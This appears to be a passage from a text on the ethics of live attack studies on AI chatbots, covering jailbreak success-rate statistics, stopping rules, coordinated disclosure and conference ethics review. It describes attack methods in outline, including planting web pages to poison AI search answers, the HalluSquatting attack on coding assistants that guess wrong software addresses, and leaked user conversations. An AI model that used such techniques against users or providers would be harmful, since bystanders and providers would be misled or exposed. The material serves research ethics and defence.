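Suppose a study plans 400 attacks on a chatbot to learn whether a jailbreak succeeds more than 20% of the time. After 40 attacks, 24 have succeeded, or 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/40), about 15 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval for the true rate runs from 45% to 75%, far above 20%. If the true rate were only 20%, 24 or more of 40 independent attempts would succeed in about one in 28 million studies.

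Running the other 360 attacks would probably narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%, but the answer to his question would still be yes. It would also produce around 216 more replies that the provider had tried to prevent.

An interval of 45% to 75% is too wide to be much use later. If the provider releases a fix and the jailbreak's success rate falls from 60% to 50%, 40 attempts are too few to show whether the fix did anything. This is a reason to plan a second test after the fix, when the provider may well help. Continuing the first test is justified only if the original plan also asked a question that needs more attempts, such as whether the jailbreak works better in some languages than in others.

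A researcher who checks the results as they come in needs a stricter threshold than one who checks once at the end. Suppose the true rate is exactly 20%, and he looks after every 40 attacks. Each time, he works out how far the observed rate is from 20%, measured in standard errors:

*z* = (observed rate − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*)

With a single look at the data, chance alone takes *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. With ten looks, that risk rises to about 19%. It doesn't multiply by ten because each look includes all the earlier data. If he looked after every attack and set no limit on their number, he would almost certainly cross the line eventually, and could then stop and report a result that was only luck.

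A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the ten looks, which raises the threshold at each look to 2.81. This is a little stricter than necessary, since 2.56 would be enough.

| Successes in the first 40 | *z* | If this is the only look | If this is the first of ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.16 | The rate is below 20% | Stop: the rate is below 20% |
| 8 | 0 | No answer | Continue |
| 14 | 2.37 | The rate is above 20% | Continue |
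| 24 | 6.32 | The rate is above 20% | Stop: the rate is above 20% |

The stricter threshold changes the decision for 14 successes but not for 24. Even a researcher who hadn't planned to look early could safely stop at 24. But he should report that he looked early and give the interval, not just the 60%, because studies that stop on a high result tend to overestimate the rate.

### Stop and notify

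Many organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and how to report a flaw. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for other federal agencies to adopt. Under the template, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. Once they have confirmed it or come across any sensitive data, they must stop the test, immediately notify the agency whose system they are testing, and show the data to nobody else.

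For an ordinary software flaw, it is sensible to stop after the first success, because opening a stranger's account once shows that it can be done. But one successful jailbreak doesn't show how often the attack works. When an attack succeeds only some of the time, the study should stop once it has enough evidence to answer its question, as it did after 40 attacks in the example.

Newer official advice has the same problem with repeated attempts. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises companies to allow a wide range of realistic tests, but its examples of what a company might prohibit include repeatedly accessing the system. A chatbot maker that copied that example into its policy would prohibit nearly all studies that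 measure how often attacks succeed.

The instruction about sensitive data applies as written. Suppose the researcher with the bin page asks a search engine about collection days, and the answer includes part of another user's conversation with the service about a divorce. He should stop and tell the provider.

A researcher who finds a fragment of another user's conversation has reason to stop there, because every further fragment he collects exposes another person to him. The people whose conversations are leaking have a real interest in somebody finding out how many of them there are, but the provider can investigate that in its own logs. If the provider dismisses the single fragment as something the model made up, the researcher can open two accounts of his own, type a distinctive phrase into one and see whether it appears in the other. He would have to stop again if anyone else's words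 turned up.

### When a test spreads or somebody objects

Suppose instead that the meaningless word from his planted page starts appearing in answers about a neighbouring district. He should take the page down, even though the spread may be the study's most interesting result, because leaving it up would turn an accident into an experiment on the people who live there. He still needs to trace the word in order to clean it up, and he can keep checking the answers after the page has gone, though he may never learn how it spread. The bixonimania preprints stayed online for two years, long after their authors knew that chatbots were repeating the claim.

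A provider's objection is harder to judge, because the provider has an interest in the result. If a company could end any study by complaining, it could block any that made it look bad. But it may also know about harm that the researcher can't see. He should stop if its engineers tell him that his requests are setting off alarms and distracting them from a real attack. He doesn't have to stop if they object only that the results will look bad, since stopping would protect no one but the company. He should pause while he finds out which kind of objection it is. A pause usually does little harm to the study, and he can work on a replica in the meantime.

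A provider may object to further testing without objecting to publication, and a researcher who stops sending requests when asked hasn't agreed to keep quiet about what he has already found. The 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners advises companies against blanket restrictions on disclosure, such as non-disclosure agreements.

A community's objection usually deserves more weight than a provider's, because its members are often the people the test affects. Even if a few angry users didn't speak for the whole forum where the Zurich researchers ran their bots, the researchers needed to ask the other members and keep the bots switched off until they had an answer.

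The case for continuing is strongest when somebody else has published a similar result. AI products change so often that a finding may be false within months, and science depends on people checking each other's work. USENIX invited papers that repeat earlier studies for its 2026 conference but will not accept them in 2027. A smaller test may be enough, though, perhaps one just large enough to show whether the success rate has changed. If the provider has already acknowledged the flaw but hasn't yet fixed it, another demonstration on the live system adds nothing.

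Researchers can fail to notice that a study is redundant because private reports don't appear in a literature search. Before a long study, they can ask the provider whether it already knows about the problem, and they should look for new publications every few weeks while the study runs.

### Who decides to stop

In many drug trials, a data monitoring committee of experts independent of the trial reviews results as they accumulate and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the study. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends that the committee have a written charter, ideally one that everyone agrees on before the first patient enrols. The committee may recommend stopping because the drug is harming people, because it clearly works, or because the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit.

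A committee monitoring a drug trial usually needs less proof to stop it for harm than for benefit. If patients on the drug seem to be dying sooner, waiting for near certainty means letting more of them die. The same rule suits live testing. A researcher should want strong evidence before announcing that a jailbreak works more than 20% of the time, but a single credible report that a resident acted on a false bin price is enough reason to take the page down.

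Committees can also recommend changing a trial instead of ending it, for example by dropping one dose or excluding a group of patients at particular risk. They can take account of results from other trials. An attack study can similarly drop a kind of test page that keeps reaching strangers and continue with the rest.

According to the FDA, US drug regulations require an independent data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which some patients can't give consent. The committee is there to watch over people who couldn't refuse. Bystanders in a live test couldn't refuse either, which is a good argument for giving someone outside the research team the power to stop the test.

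A full committee would be excessive for most attack studies, and often too slow. The FDA acknowledges that one may be impractical in a short trial, and 400 API requests can finish before a committee is able to meet. A small team would do better with a program that halts at the limits in the stopping rule, plus a colleague from another group who can disable the API key and isn't an author of the paper. The FDA also warns against committee members who already hold strong views on the treatment, so a colleague who has spent years attacking the same company might be a poor choice.

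Medical monitoring also depends on knowing who the patients are and what happens to them. In a live test, a committee could check for complaints every week, find none, and still learn nothing about the people who had believed a false answer. Monitoring therefore can't make up for a test that exposes too many people.

Some statistical stopping rules from medicine also suit attack studies poorly. One widely used rule is extremely strict at the first look and relaxes later. With ten looks, it requires a *z* of about 6.6 at the first, so the researcher with 24 successes in 40, whose *z* is 6.32, would have to keep testing. Doctors have reason to wait, because a drug that looks effective in its first patients may disappoint in later ones or turn out to have side effects. A researcher who has shown that a jailbreak usually works has much less to gain from waiting, and the provider can't start on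 a fix until he reports it.

### Telling those who can fix it

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling those who can fix a flaw, and giving them time to act, before publishing it. Publishing first gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Staying silent is also dangerous, because an attacker may find the same flaw. USENIX therefore expects researchers to disclose a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless they have convincing reasons for a different timeline. Authors who wait must explain why waiting was best for users or the public, and USENIX may reject a paper that doesn't explain this. They must also state whom they told and what happened as a result.

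In the example, the researcher should write to the provider after 40 attacks, and perhaps sooner. USENIX's exception doesn't cover waiting because a fix released halfway through would spoil his data, since that delay serves his paper and leaves users exposed. Nasr and colleagues waited fifty days to tell OpenAI that ChatGPT was repeating personal data, a delay that authors would now have to justify. A better reason to wait would be that the only known way to reach a small developer is a public forum, where attackers would read the report too.

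An embargo is an agreed period during which nobody publishes. Security researchers have often allowed 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and companies, generally aims to publish after 45 days. According to its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, the period starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the company, so the company can't extend it by not replying. CERT/CC will negotiate, and may publish earlier if there is good evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

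AI has shortened disclosure periods. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will give other organisations 30 days to fix serious flaws it finds in their software and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90 days for either, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. These limits do not cover flaws that outsiders find in Claude. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to the growing chance that someone else will use AI to find the same flaw.

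If there is a 0.5% chance each day that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance of this happening within 90 days is 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36%, compared with 14% within 30 days. If AI tools double the daily chance to 1%, the chance rises to 60% within 90 days and 26% within 30.

However, a shorter embargo helps only if the fix is ready before it ends. Otherwise, publication tells attackers about a flaw they might not have found themselves. CERT/CC regards even 45 days as a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. AI providers can add a filter to a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install an update. But the filter may catch only the wording in the report, and retraining the model takes much longer.

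When a flaw affects many companies, details under embargo are more likely to leak because more people know them, as CISA and its partners point out. A researcher who finds such a flaw can ask a body such as CISA or CERT/CC to coordinate disclosure, and then doesn't have to judge which companies to trust.

### A flaw that nobody wanted

All of this assumes that someone will accept the report. Spira and colleagues had difficulty getting theirs accepted. It described HalluSquatting, an attack that exploits AI assistants that guess the wrong address for software. Their paper reprints the replies they received between February and May 2026.

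| Recipient | Its part in the problem | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosts software | Not a security risk, since anyone may register a free name |
| Cline | Coding assistant | Would consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | Not eligible, because its programme excludes prompt injection of this kind |
| Google | Model and coding assistant | Filed a bug for a product team to assess |
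| OpenAI | Model | Out of scope for its bounty programmes |
| OpenClaw | AI assistant | Out of scope, because the user had chosen to install the add-on |
| Anthropic | Model | Closed the report and suggested another address, which hadn't answered |
| xAI | Model | Out of scope, though its safety team acknowledged a second report |
| ClawHub | Add-on marketplace | Agreed that there was a risk and was considering several fixes |
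| NanoClaw | AI assistant | Not a vulnerability, because the damage stays inside an isolated environment |

Most of these replies are defensible individually, but the attack works because all these products operate together, and each company's rules covered only its own part. GitHub lets people register unclaimed names, and it can't stop somebody else's model from guessing them. Anthropic doesn't make the assistants that installed the wrong software. The companies that do make them can say that models are known to invent things.

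A bounty programme pays for certain kinds of flaw, so "out of scope" may mean only that the company won't pay for the one reported. Spira and colleagues sensibly went on to contact security engineers at OpenAI directly and to write to the addresses that Anthropic and xAI had suggested.

ClawHub gave the most useful answer, even though it argued that its automated reviews would block malicious add-ons. It was considering reserving the names that assistants were most likely to guess, checking new names that closely resembled existing ones, and making assistants search for an add-on before installing it.

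The last of these seems to work, at least partly. When Spira and colleagues asked a January 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool for a particular program, it guessed the wrong address in 65% to 75% of runs. An April version usually searched first when asked to download the program, and was wrong in only 5.6% of those runs, but it was still wrong in 90% of runs when asked to write out the command instead. There were only about 20 runs of each kind, and nobody has shown that the researchers' report led to the change.

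The researchers' disclosure also had a gap. They write in their introduction that they told the affected companies before publishing, but their section on disclosure lists Windsurf and Copilot among those they still intended to tell. Attacks on Windsurf had the highest overall success rate of any coding assistant they tested, at 13 in 20. Unless the researchers told Windsurf's maker between writing and publishing, Windsurf's users were at risk from a published attack that the maker hadn't heard about.

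When no company accepts a flaw, a researcher should first consider whether the companies are right. If he still thinks they are wrong, he can send each one a report focused on what it could change, instead of the same account of the whole attack. He can also take the problem to a coordinator. After that, he owes the companies notice of the publication date and a reasonable wait, but he doesn't have to keep the flaw secret. Users can protect themselves against HalluSquatting by giving an assistant the full address of the software they want, but only if someone tells them about it.

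A researcher whose report is rejected should not try to prove the point with a more dramatic attack. After reading that his finding "does not present a security risk", he may want to show what happens when a stranger installs the hostile version, but a company's refusal to accept a report doesn't make its customers fair targets.

### The burden of reports

A flaw report creates work for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, though researchers tend to think of it as a favour. AI has added to this work by making flaws much easier to find than to fix. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%.

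VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker picture of the same effort. The security firm counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger but only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. But it includes thousands of findings that Anthropic hadn't yet reported to anyone, so maintainers couldn't have fixed them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the firm's figures against Anthropic's own and concluded that only part of the criticism holds. The 12% is a fairer measure, though it still leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known fix.

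Other researchers have a similar backlog of reported flaws without fixes. Matthews reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (2026) that the firm Alt Security found flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. All five flaws it had made public had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not.

Bad reports use up the time that maintainers need for good ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that in October 2026 Anthropic began sending AI-written reports that no human had checked, but only to projects that asked for them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had asked for these reports and had published 34 of them when VulnCheck looked. They had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.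 If each report took two hours to check, the rejected ones alone would have taken almost a full working week.

The duty to disclose should therefore include a duty to help assess and fix the flaw. The researcher with 24 successful jailbreaks has found one flaw, so he should send one report with the success rate and a few examples. He should check that the attack works before reporting it, and suggest a fix if he can. In its template, CISA likewise asks researchers not to submit large numbers of poor reports.

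Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, but makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. This practice can conflict with the expectation that researchers disclose every flaw immediately. Pacing the reports seems a good use of the exception USENIX allows, since a maintainer with two hundred reports may fix the worst flaws sooner if those reports arrive first. The case for delaying a single report to a large AI company with paid security staff is much weaker.

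### Cleaning up and owning up

Researchers also have to remove any pages they planted, fake accounts they created, and anything their tests stored in an agent's memory. They must delete copies of other people's data from their own machines too. Liu and colleagues set a good example by logging every post and repeating the test questions after deletion.

Deleting test software can make things worse. Spira and colleagues removed their add-ons from ClawHub when the study ended, and they won't release the hostile version. But their paper prints the wrong names that assistants tend to choose. If ClawHub lets anyone take over a deleted name, an attacker could register the ones the researchers gave up. Handing those names to ClawHub or the original developers would have been safer. The researchers recommend that platforms register likely wrong names in advance and redirect them to the real software.

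If researchers learn only after a study that they have hurt someone, USENIX expects them to take responsibility for the harm, document it, and discuss what they have done to repair it or prevent it in future. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write about how others might avoid it.

Excusing teams for unforeseen problems gives them a reason not to ask what could go wrong. Reviewers should therefore ask what a careful team would have expected. For example, a team would have a fair excuse if a search engine began showing its test page for an unrelated query after the provider changed its ranking system.

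Researchers who admit a harm may also have their paper rejected, since USENIX doesn't promise to accept such work. Some will be tempted to say nothing, which may leave the people affected acting on a false answer and may lead the next team to repeat the mistake. A team that can reach those people should tell them before it tells the conference.

### Choosing not to publish

USENIX acknowledges that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research. Few researchers like this idea, and there is a good argument against it. If attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy hides it only from their victims, and companies may delay repairs that nobody is publicly demanding.

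How much a researcher should publish depends largely on what readers could do with the information. A paper on HalluSquatting lets users and developers take precautions even if the models stay the same. A paper with a working jailbreak for dangerous biological instructions gives ordinary users no precautions to take, while an attacker needs only to copy it. The researcher should withhold such a method for as long as it works, but can still publish its success rate and say that he has told the provider.

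Researchers have several options between full publication and silence. USENIX normally requires authors to make their code and data public, but accepts an explanation instead if release would help attackers. Authors can also ask for an embargo until the conference opens. For a paper accepted in the first round for 2027, that could delay publication by almost seven months, from the January deadline for final papers until August, and few companies could reasonably ask for longer.

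Researchers may also decide against publishing because the study itself was wrong, as Wu and Lu did when they withdrew their Linux paper. Withdrawal denies researchers the reward of publication, but it can also keep others from learning from a study that has already taken up the maintainers' time. A team can give up the paper and still write a plain account of what it did, whom it affected and how it tried to put things right, as Wu and Lu partly did in their public letter.

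## Who reviews these studies, and how well review works

Researchers can decide not to publish a bad live test, but by then it has already affected bystanders. Five kinds of outsider could also reject the test, most of them before that decision, but none is sure to consider a test like the bin page in time.

| Who | When they can refuse | What they can do | How the bin-page test could get past them |
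|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Before the test | Forbid research on human subjects at its institution | The researcher collects no data about residents |
| Funder | Before and during | Make ethics review a condition of the grant | The test is so cheap that it needs no grant |
| Employer | At any time | Tell staff not to run or publish it | The company may have nobody who reviews ethics |
| Provider | Before and during | Refuse permission or close the account | The researcher may not ask, and the provider may not notice |
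| Conference | After the test | Reject the paper | Residents have already read the answers |

When a university researcher submits a paper, conference reviewers may be the first outsiders to think about the residents, months after the test. A researcher who publishes on his own website, as Saxton did, may get no outside review.

### Why an IRB may have nothing to decide

In the United States, government-funded research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), and universities generally require it for other human subjects research too. Most attacks on chatbots don't need this approval because the researcher is studying a machine. An IRB that replies "not human subjects research" has decided only that it has no authority over the study. Researchers can easily mistake this for approval, and Wu and Lu cited such a decision in defence of their Linux study.

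In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 security researchers about how they make ethical decisions. Some said that an ethics board's questions had made them notice problems they had missed. But boards rarely had the expertise to assess a technical study, and one interviewee had seen authors tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval. Another described waiting three months for a reply. Some researchers outside the US have no board at all, and one couldn't afford an external one. An industry researcher got a study reviewed only because the company was working with a university.

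Even a board that examines a study closely may approve something that other people find unacceptable. The University of Zurich approved the Reddit experiment, and an ethics board approved the public software copies in the HalluSquatting study. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX tells authors that an IRB's approval can't replace their own ethical analysis, because IRBs are not expected to know the norms of computer security. It still advises them to consult an IRB if they have one, and to say so in the paper if they don't.

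### What security researchers write about ethics

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS) and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, or 73%. Most of these contained proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and many probably had few ethical issues to discuss.

Among the remaining papers, those that involved human subjects were much more likely to discuss ethics: 102 of 116 did (88%), compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (about 21%). Most attack studies belong to the second group, where authors have no IRB form to fill in and less of a tradition to follow. When technical papers did discuss ethics, they mostly covered disclosing flaws to the affected companies. Disclosure is an important duty, but it comes after the experiment and doesn't help bystanders who were harmed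 during it.

The interviews suggest that authors think about ethics more than they write about it. Most interviewees described ethics as weighing harm against benefit, yet only 159 of the 1,154 papers discussed balancing or reducing risks. Several interviewees had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an acceptable way to test them. One decided against replicating sophisticated attacks on a university network. Dropped studies produce no papers, so a count of papers misses some of the most careful behaviour in the field. But everyone interviewed had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

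Few interviewees had formal training in ethics. They relied on instinct, experience and what their supervisors had taught them, which may explain why reviewers disagree so much. One interviewee complained that some colleagues think it is wrong to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's, yet still insist that ethics is clear-cut. Another pointed out that a reviewer can't tell whether researchers behaved ethically, only whether they "address the ethics issues in their write-up".

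*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 16 papers about 15 prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems. Such tools can help a company test its own defences, and can help a criminal get past them. Papers on 13 of the prototypes mentioned ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

The most common justification, in 60% of the papers, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. This may be true, but it would justify almost any attack tool, so it doesn't help a reviewer tell a good study from a bad one. In 20% of the papers, researchers argued that their prototype was not yet good enough to be dangerous, which can conflict with a paper's main claim that the prototype works. One team reported that its system had fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and at least partly succeeded in nine, then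 wrote in its ethics section that the system's small set of exploits limited the harm it could do.

All the teams used some form of isolated test environment. Happe and Cito note that this typically protects the researchers' own computers, but not necessarily anyone else's. One team had also run its prototype against about 50 real websites. The team found a flaw in one site and couldn't reach its creator. This led Happe and Cito to ask how the team had got approval to test the site. A reviewer should ask the same question about any live test.

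Happe and Cito have a stake in the subject, since they wrote or co-wrote three of the 16 papers and favour releasing attack tools publicly. The sample is also small. But the inconsistencies they found are easy to check, and reviewers could find many of them by comparing a paper's results with its ethics section.

### How conferences took on the job

Security conferences began to fill the gap left by IRBs about a decade ago. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (ACM CCS 2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced this change through 99 calls for papers from the same four conferences, dating back to 1998. They also interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, most of whom had chaired a conference or its ethics committee.

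USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its 2013 call, in one sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017. None referred authors to *The Menlo Report* until 2022, ten years after it appeared. In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security also set up the first ethics committees. Nine interviewees linked the growth of formal ethics review to the dispute over the Linux patches, although one thought the dispute had only sped up a change already under way.

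An ethics committee usually gets involved when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two members read it, question the authors through the submission system, and make a recommendation. They have no formal power to reject the paper; the conference chairs decide. Flagging is the weak point, because a reviewer who is interested only in the technical result may not notice that real people were using the system, and then the committee never sees the paper. One interviewee suggested that committees should also check a random sample of papers.

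Rejecting a paper can't protect the people its authors have already tested, so its main use is to deter other researchers. A former chair told Hantke and colleagues that people inclined to act unethically would have no reason to stop if nobody was ever rejected for it. Rejection is a weaker deterrent if the authors can publish elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. A conference can instead publish the paper with a critical statement on its first page, as SIGCOMM did with Encore, but authors often post their own copies online without the statement.

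### Three sets of rules in three years

For its 2025 conference, USENIX added a mandatory ethics section to papers and gave authors an extra page for it. Authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but didn't have to follow USENIX's guidelines precisely. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in the first of the year's two cycles, mainly because they lacked the section.

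These rejections were mostly for failing to follow instructions, so they don't show that a fifth of the studies were unethical. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the conference chairs' count of 350 rejections for breaking submission rules of any kind, out of 2,385 submissions that year. Of these, 245 were in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the 245 were more than 20% of first-cycle submissions, the 105 were at most about 9% of second-cycle submissions. Authors evidently learned to follow the rules, but the drop doesn't show that they learned to think about ethics.

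For 2026, USENIX also required authors to complete a stakeholder analysis or justify another approach, and to attest that they believed their research was ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or incorrectly titled.

A stakeholder analysis has four steps:

1. List everyone the research may affect, including the research team and society at large.
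2. For each of them, describe the possible harms and violations of rights, both from doing the research and from publishing it.
3. Describe what the team did to reduce each harm, and what harm remains.
4. Explain the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

Running the bin-page test could mislead residents about a price, and it uses them without their consent. Publishing it could show a fraudster how to change what a search engine shows people about council services. Replacing the false price with a meaningless word removes most of the first harm but does not address the lack of consent or the risk of fraud. The analysis is useful because it makes the researcher check each safeguard against each harm, when he might otherwise have relied on a single safeguard.

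It also helps to separate the decision to run a test from the decision about what to publish. A researcher may have been right to run a test and still have to withhold the method. Other people may also need the results of a test that should not have been run.

Even the first step can be hard. One network researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that researchers can't know who is using a network they interfere with, or how the interference affects those people. Davis and colleagues wrote their guide specifically to help with this step, and included worked examples based on their own laboratory's papers. The other problem is that the team does the analysis itself, which no guide can solve. USENIX tells authors to ask how someone not involved in the research would judge it, but authors could also give the analysis to such a person before the research starts.

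In July 2026, USENIX (2026) made the appendix optional again for its 2027 conference, though it is "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on studies with new or substantial risks. Studies that attack a public AI search engine would often carry such risks. The final versions of the first papers accepted under the new rule aren't due until 14 January 2027, so it is too early to tell how many authors will stop writing the appendix.

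### Different rules at different conferences

| Conference | Ethics statement | Who examines papers that raise concerns |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Mandatory for 2025 and 2026, encouraged for 2027 | An ethics committee |
| ACM CCS | Follows USENIX's 2026 policy for its own 2026 conference | The chairs of each subject track |
| IEEE S&P | Not mandatory in early 2026 | An ethics committee |
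| NDSS | Not mandatory in early 2026 | An ethics committee |

The table lists the committees that existed in early 2026, when Hantke and colleagues finished their interviews. ACM CCS had no central committee and no apparent plans for one. It didn't strictly require IRB approval, and it asked authors to reason about ethics beyond what an IRB would want.

Research on language models may also go to a machine-learning conference. USENIX accepts papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection only if they matter to systems security more broadly, so a narrower jailbreak study may have to be submitted elsewhere. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist. Several people told Hantke and colleagues that security conferences should adopt something similar, with standard questions and space for free text. A checklist takes less time and makes the ethics section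 harder to forget, but it can also encourage authors to tick boxes without much thought.

Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year. Researchers whose paper is rejected by one conference may have to rewrite the ethics section for the next, even though the study hasn't changed, and this takes effort that would be better put into the study itself.

### Reflection or boilerplate?

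A good argument for mandatory ethics statements is that authors who don't realise ethics applies to their work will skip an optional one. One person told Hantke and colleagues that these authors tend to write the papers with the worst ethical problems. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX's 2025 conference than for any other.

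The opponents say that compulsory statements are a poor way to get people to think about ethics, but they don't usually say that ethics is unimportant. A conference chair reported that almost everyone they had talked to hated the new rule. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as certain studies in cryptography, needed no detailed discussion of ethics. One senior researcher compared the requirement with strict password rules, which reduce security by leading people to reuse passwords.

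Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. Reviewers may also be using language models. Pöpper, who co-chaired the NDSS 2025 programme, warns that generative AI encourages superficial reviews that read like checklists. If language models write both the ethics statement and the review, a live test could pass ethics review without anyone having considered its effects on bystanders.

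Using AI can also help researchers think through a study's effects. For example, a model's output might remind the researcher with the bin page that the real council will have to answer residents' calls. USENIX's 2027 rules allow authors to use AI if they review the text as carefully as if they had written it. But a model can produce a convincing paragraph about safeguards whether or not the team used any, so reviewers should ask for facts they can check, such as the dates when test pages went up and came down, the number of requests, and a copy of the message to the provider.

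Both sides are probably right about some authors. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and Hantke and colleagues warn that theirs can't show how common each view is. Neither interview study measured whether mandatory statements had made experiments safer. To find out, researchers would need to compare how teams designed similar experiments, including abandoned ones, before and after a rule change such as USENIX's reversal.

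Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section mandatory for now, but letting authors exempt themselves after answering a few questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. This would spare most cryptographers from writing a section that adds nothing. But it still relies on authors to recognise an ethical problem, and in the worst cases they don't. For live tests, it would work better to ask whether the team sent requests or content to a system that other people were using. Authors can answer that correctly without knowing any ethics, and if they answer yes, the paper could go directly to the ethics committee.

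### Reviewing a test before it runs

Even when a conference asks better ethics questions, they can come too late to change a study. Many interviewees in both studies wanted advice while they could still change their plans. Three junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult ethics committees early, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no time for it. One such advice service closed because few people used it. One explanation was that the researchers who most need an ethics committee are unlikely to think of asking one. Early advice would therefore help conscientious researchers with hard cases, but it wouldn't catch careless ones unless it were compulsory.

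Preregistration would take less work. The team would register its whole plan before the experiment, not just its query budget, as many medical researchers do. For a live test, the record could include the question, the stopping rule and the date for removing any planted pages. Reviewers could then compare the plan with what happened. A registered removal date would have made it harder for the bixonimania team to leave its preprints up. The record would have to stay private until the study is published, since a public one could warn the provider or give attackers ideas. Registration doesn't require anyone to approve the plan, so a team could register a harmful experiment and run it as planned.

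A shared review board could refuse such a plan. Hantke and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for federated review boards that would assess studies at an early stage. They also asked their interviewees to rate a single ethics committee for all four conferences, which scored an average of 4.0 out of 5. Adding outside ethics experts to committees scored 4.6, and USENIX had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers told interviewees to ignore feasibility.

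The main difficulty with a shared board would be setting it up and running it. The conferences are managed separately, have tight schedules, and already struggle to find enough reviewers. People in both studies asked who would pay for a board and who would serve on it. A board would also need a way to make researchers use it. The conferences could refuse papers on risky live tests that hadn't had early review, but then a slow board could delay urgent work on a flaw that attackers were already using. The board would need a fast procedure for those cases, and small teams without an IRB would need access on the same terms as large ones.

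Hantke and colleagues have started an open ethics wiki that collects existing policies and lets people discuss new ones. The wiki can't be used to block a study, and one junior researcher admitted that they wouldn't read educational material before writing an ethics section. It would be more useful if it included real cases. Several interviewees wanted examples of actual studies, and Hantke and colleagues suggest publishing anonymised decisions to reject papers on ethical grounds. A researcher planning something like the bin-page test could then look up what reviewers had objected to in similar studies while the page was still a draft.
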